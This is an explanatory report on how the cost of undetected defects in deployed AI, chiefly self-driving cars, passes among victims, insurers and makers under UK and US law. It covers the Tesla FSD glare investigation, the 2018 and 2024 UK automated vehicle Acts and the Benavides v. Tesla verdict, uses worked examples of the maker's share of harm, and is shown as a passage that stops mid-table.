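# Who Ends Up Bearing the Cost of Undetected Defects in Deployed AI

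## How the cost of a defect passes from the injured to the maker

When an AI system injures someone or destroys something of value, the rules of tort (the law of civil wrongs), contract and insurance determine who bears the cost. Their outcome is least predictable when the harm comes from a latent defect, a fault present at release or after an update that the maker has not found. The maker is the company that designs the AI system and controls its software, and the deployer is the business, hospital or person that puts it to use. The deployer, the deployer's insurer or the injured person very often pays before the maker does, and later claims may move all, some or none of the loss to the maker.

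An AI system owns nothing and cannot pay. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a California law, AB 316, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously. The law does not settle how the user and the developer should divide the cost.

### A fault that appears only in low sun

In November 2023 Johna Story, aged 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y running Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance system, struck and killed her. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024. FSD relies on cameras alone to view the road, and separate software is meant to detect when glare or other conditions impair them and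 warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes how its engineers suspect this software failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it missed the glare or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency counted nine such crashes, one of them fatal, among an estimated 2.4 million cars with the system.

Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the parties settled on undisclosed terms. So outsiders cannot tell what Tesla paid, what the driver paid, or whether an insurer paid on the driver's behalf.

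In a hypothetical case, a courier firm buys cars whose driving system fails to detect pedestrians against a low sun. One evening, one of the cars hits a woman crossing the road. The total cost of her injuries, lost earnings and care is £1m.

At first she bears the whole cost. If she has health or income insurance, it may pay something early. This is first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses. The courier firm has third-party insurance, also called liability insurance, which covers what the policyholder owes to other people. Insurance of any kind can make people less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that it is typically worse under third-party policies. Someone insured against her own injuries still does not want to be hurt, whereas a firm with liability cover is protected from the cost of injuries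 to other people.

To get money from the courier's insurer, the woman needs a legal claim against the courier. The usual claim is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Suppose the claim succeeds and the insurer pays her £800,000. She never recovers the other £200,000 because she settled early and could not document all her lost earnings.

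After paying the loss, the insurer can turn to the maker through subrogation. IRMI's *What is subrogation* explains that "the rights of the insured" to recover the loss pass to the insurer, either under the policy or by law. Under the woman's own health policy, she is the insured, so her insurer would take over her claim. Under the courier's liability policy, the courier is the insured, so the insurer would take over the courier's right to make the maker contribute. Statutes can also give insurers a similar right of their own.

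The courier's insurer must then show that the maker, too, was liable to the woman. It could try to prove negligence in the design or testing of the software, or rely on strict product liability, which covers harm caused by a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 introduced strict liability for personal injury and some property damage. The official law-reform body, the Law Commission, says in *Product liability*, its page on its review of the Act, that claimants may still face significant hurdles in proving that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, above all in complex technical cases. The maker may also have a development risk defence, which succeeds if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but not merely because the maker failed to look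 for it.

Suppose the insurer overcomes these obstacles, and the court finds the maker equally to blame with the courier's driver, who should have been watching the road. Comparative fault divides damages among those responsible, including the injured person, by their percentage of blame, so the maker bears half of the £800,000. Legislators sometimes write such a division into AI law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving generative AI, cites a 2026 Colorado law that splits fault between developers and deployers by their relative blame in certain discrimination cases. The details of these rules can greatly change who pays how much. Under a 50% bar, an injured person who carries half the blame collects nothing. Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault,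 who must then recover the others' shares from them.

In this crash, the maker has paid £400,000 of a £1m harm. The maker's share, *s*, is the fraction of the total harm from a defect that the maker ultimately bears, so here *s* is 0.4.

Contract terms could have changed that figure. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over some period. If the courier's purchase agreement had capped its recoveries from the maker at £50,000, the insurer would have recovered £50,000, because it takes over the courier's right with any limits attached, and *s* would have been 0.05. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover specified losses or liabilities of another. If the courier had promised to indemnify the maker against accident claims, *s* could have been zero. Neither term would bind the pedestrian, who signed no contract and could still sue the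 maker directly.

English lawyers expect contracts to pass much of the cost of a defect from the injured to the maker. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The taskforce wrote in its earlier draft, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the "ability to pass losses up the chain" typically depends on warranties, indemnities, limitations and exclusions. Contract matters most where the loss is purely financial, because the law of negligence then gives no claim unless a "special relationship" exists. A business that loses a week's trade to faulty software may therefore be able to claim only under its contract.

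### Who pays first, who pays last and who could have found the fault

The first payer is whoever bears the loss before any recovery claim. In the invented crash, that was the pedestrian and, soon afterwards, the courier's insurer. The last payers are those who still bear the loss after all claims are resolved. Here, the maker bears £400,000, the insurer £400,000 and the pedestrian £200,000. The insurer will try to pass its share on through premiums, so that some of it falls on uninvolved courier firms. Fast payment by an insurer helps an injured person, but it affects the maker's incentives only if the insurer later recovers the money from the maker.

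With AI systems, the maker is usually the one who could have found the fault. The pedestrian had no dealings with the software. The courier could notice odd behaviour on its own routes, and its insurer a run of claims, but neither could inspect the code, replay camera footage from the whole fleet or run the system through thousands of simulated sunsets.

The Tesla investigation shows how much of the relevant evidence the maker holds. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asked Tesla for any validation work in poor visibility from before or after its 2021 change to cameras alone. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thought relevant to what the company understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla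 until 23 September to complete its answers on that document and on seven other requests. NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged". If the documents show that Tesla knew of the weakness before the crashes, the defect was not latent in the sense used here, and Tesla's failure would be not acting on it rather than not searching for it.

Even a maker with all the data may search it badly. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which the system was engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Such a gap makes the fault harder to find after release. It may also keep claims from reaching the maker, since an injured person who does not know that the software was driving has little reason to sue the company that wrote it.

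### When a search is worth its cost

A simple model relates the maker's share of a defect's cost to its decision to search for the defect. The defect exists with probability *q*, and a search costing *c* would find it, if it exists, with probability *d*. An undetected defect causes harm *H*. Fixing a detected one costs *F* and prevents the harm. For the low-sun fault, *c* might be the price of testing at dawn and dusk, and *F* the price of a software update or the higher price of new cameras.

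Without a search, society's expected loss is *qH*. With one, society pays *c* for certain, pays *F* if the search finds a defect (probability *qd*), and still suffers *H* if a defect exists and the search misses it (probability *q*(1 − *d*)). Subtracting the second total from the first shows that the search is worth it to society if

*qd*(*H* − *F*) > *c*.

The maker does the same sum, except that only the fraction *s* of the harm comes back to it, while it pays the whole of *c* and *F*. For the maker, the search is worth it if

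*qd*(*sH* − *F*) > *c*.

If *q* = 0.1, *d* = 0.5, *H* = £100m, *F* = £10m and *c* = £2m, the search has a 0.05 chance of finding a defect. Each discovery saves society £90m after repairs, so the expected social gain is £4.5m. Society should want the search because it costs only £2m. If the maker bears the same share of the harm as in the invented crash, *s* = 0.4, a discovery saves it £40m in liability and costs it £10m in repairs. Its expected gain is 0.05 × £30m, or £1.5m, which is less than the £2m cost of the search, so it does not search.

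| Maker's share *s* | Maker's expected gain from searching | Gain minus the £2m search cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £0 | −£2.0m |
| 0.2 | £0.5m | −£1.5m |
| 0.4 | £1.5m | −£0.5m |
| 0.5 | £2.0m | £0 |
| 0.7 | £3.0m | +£1.0m |
| 1.0 | £4.5m | +£2.5m |

The maker breaks even at *s* = 0.5. In general, the break-even share is (*F* + *c*/*qd*)/*H*, which rises quickly as defects become less likely. If *q* is halved to 0.05, the search is still just worthwhile for society, with a gain of £2.25m against a cost of £2m, but the maker must bear 90% of the harm to break even. A moderate share of the loss can therefore lead a company to search for common faults but not rare ones.

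The threshold is lower for a maker that already knows of the defect, because it doesn't have to pay for a search. It repairs the defect whenever *sH* exceeds *F*, which with these figures means any share above 0.1. If its share is between 0.1 and 0.5, the maker would fix a defect that somebody showed it but would not pay to look for one.

The figures are illustrative, and the model is crude. It assumes that a fix works completely, which may be optimistic. Tesla began developing an update to its degradation software the day after it reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA, and by the company's analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. If the fix in the worked example prevented only a third of the harm, the social gain would fall to about £1.2m and the search would not be worth £2m to anyone. The model also treats *c* as the full cost of searching.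 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to a further cost, the risk of creating evidence of negligence, which leads firms to bury the findings of their own investigations. Economists have long studied how liability affects prevention and the search for information. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, cite Steven Shavell's 1987 work for the basic point that whoever bears the loss decides how much to invest in preventing it.

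Several things reduce *s*. Some injured people never bring a claim, and others cannot prove theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Courts assign part of the blame to drivers, doctors or users. Contracts cap what customers can recover, and a maker may be insolvent by the time of judgment.

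Other pressures can make up for a low *s*. A maker whose product hurts people may lose sales, have to recall the product or face a regulator's penalties. Its insurers may also charge higher premiums, and its customers may demand lower prices, to reflect the risk. In the worked example, with *s* at 0.4, the maker would break even on the search if an undetected defect cost it a further £10m in these ways.

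## Britain makes the motor insurer pay first: the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018

In the courier crash, the pedestrian had to show that someone had been careless before the courier's insurer owed her anything. Parliament removed that step for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. The motor insurer pays the victim directly, even if no human was at fault, and can then claim the money from anyone else who was liable. This gives victims a solvent payer who is easy to find. It does less to move the loss to the maker, because the insurer's claim against the maker still depends on the older law of negligence and product liability.

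### What the insurer owes

Under section 2, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place, the insurer is liable for the resulting damage. The victim need not prove negligence or a defect. The Act does not define "caused", except to include accidents that the vehicle only partly caused. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a car that was driving properly caused an accident when, for example, a cyclist swerved into its path.

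The person behind the wheel can claim too, although compulsory motor insurance normally covers only third parties. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules for self-driving vehicles, notes that the new liability may also cover the person who would otherwise have been driving.

The insurer pays for death, personal injury and most property damage, with property damage capped at the limit the Road Traffic Act 1988 sets for compulsory cover. It does not have to pay under section 2 for the automated vehicle itself, goods the vehicle was carrying for hire or reward, or other property in the insured person's custody. Some public bodies are allowed to run vehicles without insurance, and they pay victims themselves.

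No policy term can limit or exclude this liability, except as section 4 allows. An insurer that suspected a hidden fault in one maker's software could charge more to cover the car or decline to cover it, but it could not sell a policy that excluded crashes caused by the fault.

Section 3 reduces the payment if the injured person helped to cause the accident or the harm. The court applies the ordinary rules on contributory negligence, Britain's version of comparative fault, and treats the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was inappropriate to do so. That exception should seldom apply when the defect is latent. An owner who switched the system on at sunset could hardly have known that low sun was dangerous unless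 the manual warned of it, and the faulty system would usually be at least part of the cause.

Under section 4, a policy may exclude the insured person's own losses if the accident resulted directly from software changes that the policy prohibits and that the person made or knew about, or from a failure to install an update that the person knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if the vehicle would be unsafe without it. Other victims still collect from the insurer, which can then recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy provides. If an employee drives a company car and does not hold the policy, the exclusion for software changes applies only if the employee knew that the policy prohibited them.

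The rule on updates has no effect while a defect is latent, because nobody can know that an update is safety-critical until the fault it repairs has been found. Once the maker has found the defect and issued a fix, owners who ignore the fix can bear part of the cost of later crashes.

### The claim against whoever was responsible

Section 5 gives the insurer a statutory right that works much like subrogation. Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes the victim, anyone else who was liable to the victim has the same liability to the insurer. This right replaces the insurer's claim for contribution against that person under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

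The insurer has two years to sue from the date of the settlement or judgment. The 2018 Act put that limit in section 10A of the Limitation Act 1980 for England and Wales, and in the equivalent Scottish statute. In England and Wales, deliberate concealment by the maker can postpone the deadline, but the fact that nobody knew of the defect cannot, so the two years may run out before anyone discovers it.

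Suppose the courier's cars had been fully self-driving and within the Act. Nobody in the car would have had a duty to watch the road, so the driver's half of the blame would disappear, and the maker might be the only other party liable. An insurer that had settled with the pedestrian for £800,000 could then recover all of it, raising the maker's share *s* from 0.4 to 0.8. The insurer would have to give her anything it recovered beyond what it had paid, so it would have little reason to pursue the last £200,000 of her loss. If neither the insurer nor the pedestrian sued the maker, *s* would be zero.

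### An empty list, and the change due in 2027

The Act applies only to vehicles on a list that the Secretary of State for Transport must keep. The insurer's liability and its right of recovery came into force on 21 April 2021. On 2 May 2026, the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still listed no vehicles.

Cars with driver assistance cannot go on the list, however capable they are, because a vehicle is "driving itself" only when no individual controls it or needs to monitor it. This excludes the version of Tesla's FSD involved in the Arizona crash. *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (Wilson, 2026) describes the London taxi service of the software company Wayve and the ride-hailing company Uber as supervised, so that service is excluded too. A pedestrian injured by one of these cars is in the same position as the courier's victim.

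The first vehicles covered by the Act will probably come from a pilot scheme for cars without a safety driver. To join, an operator must get its vehicle listed under the Act and hold a motor policy that covers the insurer's liability under section 2, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Regulations allowing permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

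The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will abolish the list. The Secretary of State will instead authorise vehicles that can travel autonomously, safely and legally in stated places and conditions. Sections 2 to 5 of the 2018 Act will then apply to authorised vehicles, and a vehicle will be "driving itself" whenever it is travelling with an authorised feature engaged. This definition should make it easier to tell from a vehicle's records whether it was driving itself.

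Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company generally responsible for keeping it safe and legal. This will probably be the carmaker or the software developer. The company must be in good financial standing, which reduces the risk that an insurer wins its claim but finds nobody able to pay. However, the 2024 Act does not make the entity automatically liable to the insurer.

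Regulators will be able to order an entity to compensate other road users, which could move some of the loss to the maker without a lawsuit. Giving a regulator false safety information, or failing to provide safety information it has required, will be a crime. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A maker that never looked for a fault may have nothing to withhold, unless the authorisation rules require it to collect the relevant data. The 2024 Act allows for such rules, and what they require may do more than the prison terms to make companies look for latent defects.

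None of this can begin until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on 17 June. The draft contains ten principles and the consultation closes on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport expects the rest of the 2024 Act to come into force in late 2027.

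### Getting the vehicle's data

An insurer that wants its money back from the maker must first find out what the car was doing. After an ordinary collision, insurers rely heavily on the driver's account, but the occupant of a self-driving car may not have been watching the road, and a robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has no occupant.

The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, whose joint review led to the 2024 Act, recommended recording at least the date, time and location whenever the self-driving feature switched on or off, signalled for a human to take over, or detected a collision. Under draft United Nations guidelines, as the Department for Transport describes them, a vehicle in a collision would probably also have to store its sensor data, its movements, and the braking, steering and acceleration commands the system had issued.

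The basic record determines who pays first. If the system was on and caused the crash, the insurer pays under section 2, and an injured occupant can claim. If it was off, the driver claims on the policy as usual, pays the excess and may lose a no-claims discount. A driver at fault generally gets nothing for their own injuries without extra cover. Drivers therefore have a strong reason to say the car was driving itself, and insurers have a reason to check whether it was.

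The basic record could show that the courier's car was driving itself at 4.12pm and struck something at 4.13pm, but it does not show why the car crashed, including whether glare played a part. Sensor data would help. To prove a design fault, the insurer might also want records from other cars, the history of software changes and the results of the maker's tests in low sun. The maker holds nearly all of this evidence.

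The two Law Commissions recommended that whoever controls the data should have a legal duty to disclose what insurers need to decide claims fairly and accurately. The 2024 Act contains no such duty, but it allows the government to create one through the conditions of authorisation and operators' licences. In the call for evidence, which ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, the Department for Transport accepted the recommendation and said it would "consider mandating" disclosure. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a "pivotal unresolved issue". Without a duty, insurers would have to rely on agreements with makers and consent from policyholders. They could also ask a court to order disclosure, which would cost more.

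Before the call for evidence, the law firm Keoghs warned insurers in *Autonomous Vehicles Policy* that the burden of proof in subrogated claims "could become untenable" without reliable duties to share data. The Department for Transport reports that manufacturers have generally supported sharing what insurers need to determine liability, but insist that the amount be proportionate to the purpose. There are also concerns that some of the data is commercially sensitive. Besides a record of who was in control, insurers have pressed for location data, which they say German law already requires. They would also like to use vehicle data to set premiums and to investigate cases where a self-driving car caused a crash between other vehicles.

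The manufacturers' concern has some force when an insurer wants to track where every customer drives, but less when the insurer wants to know whether one fault explains 50 similar crashes. A rule that released only the records of the car involved in each crash would be proportionate in a narrow sense, but it would make faults shared by several cars hard to prove.

The two Law Commissions proposed keeping the data for 39 months, which is the usual three-year limit for an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the records. The government is considering making this compulsory. The period suits the victim's claim better than the insurer's claim against the maker. A victim might sue just before the third anniversary of the crash and settle two years later, and the insurer would then have another two years to sue the maker. That deadline would fall about seven years after the crash, roughly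 45 months after the maker could have deleted the records. A prudent insurer would therefore have to secure the data when the victim's claim arrived, before it knew whether recovery from the maker was worth attempting.

The law firm Clyde & Co wrote in *Automated vehicles* (2025) that a consultation on draft regulations could realistically be expected in the second half of 2026. By late November 2026, no government decision or draft rule on insurers' access to data appears to have followed. On 25 November, Allchorne (2026), in *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, advised insurers to request only core data sets where possible. This may make it easier to agree on a disclosure duty, but it risks leaving insurers with enough data to pay claims and too little to recover what they paid.

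### Proving that the maker was liable

Once the insurer has the records, it must show that the maker would have been liable to the victim. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian whom a careful driver would have seen looks defective by this test. The maker could reply that its cars crash less often than human drivers do, and that nobody is entitled to expect a car that never fails. Both sides could cite the 2024 Act, whose safety principles must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The insurer would apply that standard to the individual crash, while the maker would apply it to its whole fleet. No British court has had to choose between these approaches for a self-driving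 car.

It is also doubtful whether software is a product under the 1987 Act, which defines a product as "any goods or electricity" and includes components. Its definition of goods mentions vehicles, ships, aircraft, substances and growing crops, but not software. English courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat a program as goods unless it is supplied on a disk or other physical object. In *Computer Associates v The Software Incubator* (2018), a dispute over a sales agent's rights, the Court of Appeal held that software delivered electronically was not goods. The European Court of Justice reached the opposite result on the same agency rules in 2021, but neither court was interpreting the 1987 Act.

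Doubt about whether software is a product may not matter much for a fault that was in the car when it left the factory. The car is plainly a product, and a car that cannot detect pedestrians at sunset is unsafe whatever the legal status of its code. A fault that arrives later in an update over the internet is more difficult. The producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, so it could argue that the car was sound when sold and that the update was never a product. A software company that supplies its system to a carmaker could also argue that its software is not a product. The insurer might then have a strict liability claim against the carmaker alone, and the carmaker would have to recover from the software company under their contract. The Law Commission's 2026 proposals address the legal status of software.

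The 1987 Act also leaves out some property losses that the motor insurer must pay. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, property claims of £275 or less, or damage to property that people ordinarily use for business or that the victim mainly used for business. If a self-driving car breaks a shop window, the insurer must pay the shopkeeper under section 2 of the 2018 Act but cannot recover that money from the maker through strict liability.

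| Loss in a crash caused by a self-driving car | Insurer pays under the 2018 Act | Maker strictly liable under the 1987 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian or occupant | Yes | Yes, if the product was defective |
| A neighbour's private car | Yes | Yes, if the product was defective and the loss exceeds £275 |
| A shop window or another firm's van | Yes | No |
| The self-driving car itself | No, though a comprehensive policy may | No |

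To recover the cost of the shop window, the insurer has to prove negligence. It must identify something a reasonable maker would have done differently, such as testing the cameras at dawn and dusk or investigating early reports of missed pedestrians. The court therefore looks directly at whether the maker searched for the defect, and the insurer needs more evidence from inside the company than for its other claims. Negligence does not cover the damaged car, because English law generally treats a product's damage to itself as a purely financial loss.

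The maker may still have the development risk defence against a strict liability claim. This should be hard to establish for a failure caused by low sun, a familiar hazard that any developer can reproduce on a test track. It is more plausible for a failure that depends on a rare combination of inputs, because the maker could argue that no known testing method would have found it. The maker can also blame the victim, or an owner who did not install an update.

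### When a recovery claim is worth bringing

Suppose a self-driving car reverses into a neighbour's parked car, and the insurer pays £4,000 for the repair. Expert evidence that the software was defective would cost £30,000, and the insurer would have a 50% chance of winning if it sued. The expected recovery is £2,000, much less than the evidence would cost, so the insurer should not sue. In England a claim of this size would normally go to the small claims track, where even a successful claimant recovers little of its legal costs.

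Now suppose the same fault has caused 200 such accidents, and one expert investigation will serve for all of them. If *n* is the number of claims, *p* the chance of success, *L* the value of each claim, *E* the cost of the expert evidence and *h* the cost of handling each claim, then suing is worthwhile if

*n*(*pL* − *h*) > *E*.

With handling costs of £500 a claim, each one adds £1,500 to the expected gain, and the insurer breaks even at 20 claims.

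| Claims from the same fault | Expected recovery | Expected gain after £30,000 of evidence and £500 per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,000 | −£28,500 |
| 10 | £20,000 | −£15,000 |
| 20 | £40,000 | £0 |
| 50 | £100,000 | +£45,000 |
| 200 | £400,000 | +£270,000 |

The claims will largely succeed or fail together because they allege the same defect. With 200 claims, the insurer is equally likely to come out £670,000 ahead or lose £130,000. In litigation on this scale, the losing side usually also has to pay much of the winner's legal costs, which raises the stakes for both.

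The 200 accidents may also be spread among several insurers. If ten insurers have 20 claims each, none expects to gain by suing alone, although together they would expect to gain £270,000. They need a way to recognise that they are paying for the same fault and to share the cost of proving it. Delay also reduces the expected gain because of the two-year limit. An insurer that settles 50 claims a year for four years and notices the pattern only at the end can still sue on about 100 of them, so its expected gain falls from £270,000 to £120,000.

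A £3m injury claim with the same chance of success, however, has an expected value of £1.5m, which would pay for a thorough investigation. The right of recovery is therefore most likely to work for catastrophic injuries and for faults that produce many similar claims at one insurer, and least likely to work for scattered small losses. Those small losses can still be an early sign of a dangerous defect, if the fault that dents a parked car could also injure a child.

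### If insurers and makers settle in bulk

Insurers and the makers of self-driving systems may prefer to avoid these cases. British motor insurers once used "knock-for-knock" agreements, under which each paid for its own policyholder's car regardless of who was to blame, because arguing over each collision cost too much. Insurers and makers could reach similar agreements, though none appears to be public so far.

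The maker's incentive to prevent crashes would depend on how the payment was calculated. Suppose the maker agrees to pay 40% of every claim from a crash in which its system was driving, without proof of a defect. It pays £320,000 for the 200 accidents and saves £1,600 for each further accident it prevents. If it pays a flat £320,000 a year instead, the insurer receives the same amount, but one more crash costs the maker nothing until the parties renegotiate. If the insurer agrees not to sue in return for something else, such as access to data, the maker pays none of these losses. The first arrangement could give the maker a better incentive than litigation does, because the maker would pay something even for faults that no insurer could prove.

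On an optimistic view, the 2018 Act turns motor insurers into indirect regulators of software. An injured person usually deals with a maker once, whereas an insurer handles claims every year and can compare different models or software versions. It has lawyers and money, and it can demand a repair as part of a settlement. It can also charge more to insure a car with a poor record, which makes the car harder to sell. However, insurers' general record as indirect regulators is disputed.

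On the pessimistic reading, the insurer simply raises its prices. If it has 2 million policyholders, the £800,000 cost of the 200 accidents adds 40p to each premium. Few customers would notice, and an insurer whose competitors face similar costs has little to gain from a difficult lawsuit. Motorists, including those who drive ordinary cars, would then pay for the maker's defect.

Which reading is right depends largely on whether premiums differ between models and software versions. If an insurer prices each system separately, the people who buy a defective system pay for its defects through their premiums, which affects the maker's sales. The insurer has to spread the cost across all the systems if it cannot tell them apart. Access to data therefore matters even if insurers never sue, and the government has yet to decide whether makers should share it for pricing, among other uses. Even accurate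 pricing responds slowly to a latent defect, because the insurer learns of it only from crashes.

Jess Scaife of the insurer Intact said in June 2026 that motor insurers were not yet ready for the liability and recovery problems of connected and autonomous vehicles (Hughes, 2026, *Intact's Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims*). Insurers appear to have no experience of recovery under section 5. No vehicle was on the list up to May 2026, so before then no insurer could have owed anything under section 2 or had anything to recover, and no recovery appears to have taken place since.

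Official evidence may be slow to arrive, because the 2024 Act gives the Secretary of State two years from the first authorisation to report to Parliament on how the insurance provisions are working. The report must assess whether self-driving vehicles have appropriate insurance, but it need not examine how much of the cost insurers recover from makers.

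## A jury splits the blame for a crash: Benavides v. Tesla

Britain has a statute for recovering the cost of a crash from the maker, but there are no cases under it. In the United States, a federal jury in Miami found on 1 August 2025 that a driver was 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a collision that killed one bystander and badly injured another. The jury set compensation at $129m, of which Tesla's share was $42.6m. It also awarded $200m in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish and deter a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. If the award survives Tesla's appeal, the company will pay $242.6m, nearly twice the jury's valuation of the harm.

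### The crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within the lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Autopilot limited the car to 45mph on this kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator, which suspended that limit but left the steering on, and reached 62mph.

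Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not warn McGee about any of them or apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched off with a visual alert, without indicating why.

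### The claims and Tesla's defence

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and the case went to trial on strict product liability alone. Florida courts treat a design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if failing to use a reasonable alternative design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under a state statute, juries must consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, which protects makers in a similar way to the development risk defence.

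The plaintiffs alleged three design faults. Autopilot had no geofence, a software limit on where drivers can use a feature. It monitored McGee's attention through his hands on the wheel, not with a camera. The car's emergency braking responded only to obstacles in its own lane. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate, partly because the manual was available only electronically and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged drivers to expect too much of Autopilot.

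In its post-verdict motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. He admitted that he would have seen the junction if he had looked up. He had never read the manual, so Tesla argued that a better one would have made no difference. Tesla also counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, but according to the court's pre-trial account, the only alert in the final 66 seconds appeared as Autopilot switched off.

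McGee's testimony helped both sides. He said he had known that watching the road was his job but had thought Autopilot would stop for a parked car. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot.

### How much Tesla already knew

Tesla could see most of the alleged fault. It told owners in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet let them switch it on elsewhere. Its records showed that McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. Each time, he could restore the system by shifting into park and back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla objected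 that this opinion was speculative, but the judge let the jury hear it.

After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, urged Tesla and five other carmakers to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. Tesla did not reply. It points out that NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, later rejected those recommendations. But NHTSA then concluded that Autopilot's controls did not sufficiently ensure that drivers paid attention. Tesla recalled the affected cars but still did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads.

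The missing geofence, the weak lockout and the limits on emergency braking were therefore design choices, which Tesla defends as reasonable for 2019. One part of the failure may have been a defect Tesla did not know about. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said the car detected that the road was ending but still plotted a drivable path into the wilderness beyond it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

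The verdict is better evidence of what a maker pays for a defect it chose not to fix than of what it pays for one it never found.

### The maker's share with and without punitive damages

The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70m and those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59m, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*. Tesla owes 33% of the $129m total, or $42.57m, so the maker's share *s* is 0.33 on compensatory damages alone.

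Punitive damages require stronger proof. The jury had to find "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence, meaning conscious disregard for other people's safety. The judge also told jurors to consider Tesla's financial resources, so a smaller company with the same defect might have paid less. The $200m in punitive damages brings Tesla's total to $242.57m and raises *s* to 1.88. A value above 1 means the maker pays more than the cost of the harm.

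A Florida statute generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the parties disagree about which compensatory figure to multiply. Tesla uses the $42.57m it owes, which gives a cap of $127.71m and an *s* of 1.32. Using the full $129m would raise the cap to $387m, which would not affect the award. Tesla argues that this reading could produce absurd results. A defendant 1% to blame for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation and could owe $900,000 in punitive damages. The parties also made a pre-trial agreement to limit punitive damages, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that they disagree about the base figure in that agreement too.

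Tesla's lowest alternative is based on the US Constitution. Tesla argues that due process limits punitive damages to its own share of the compensation.

| Outcome | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total | Maker's share *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m | 0.33 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's compensatory damages | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m | 0.66 |
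| Punitive damages capped at three times that amount | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m | 1.32 |
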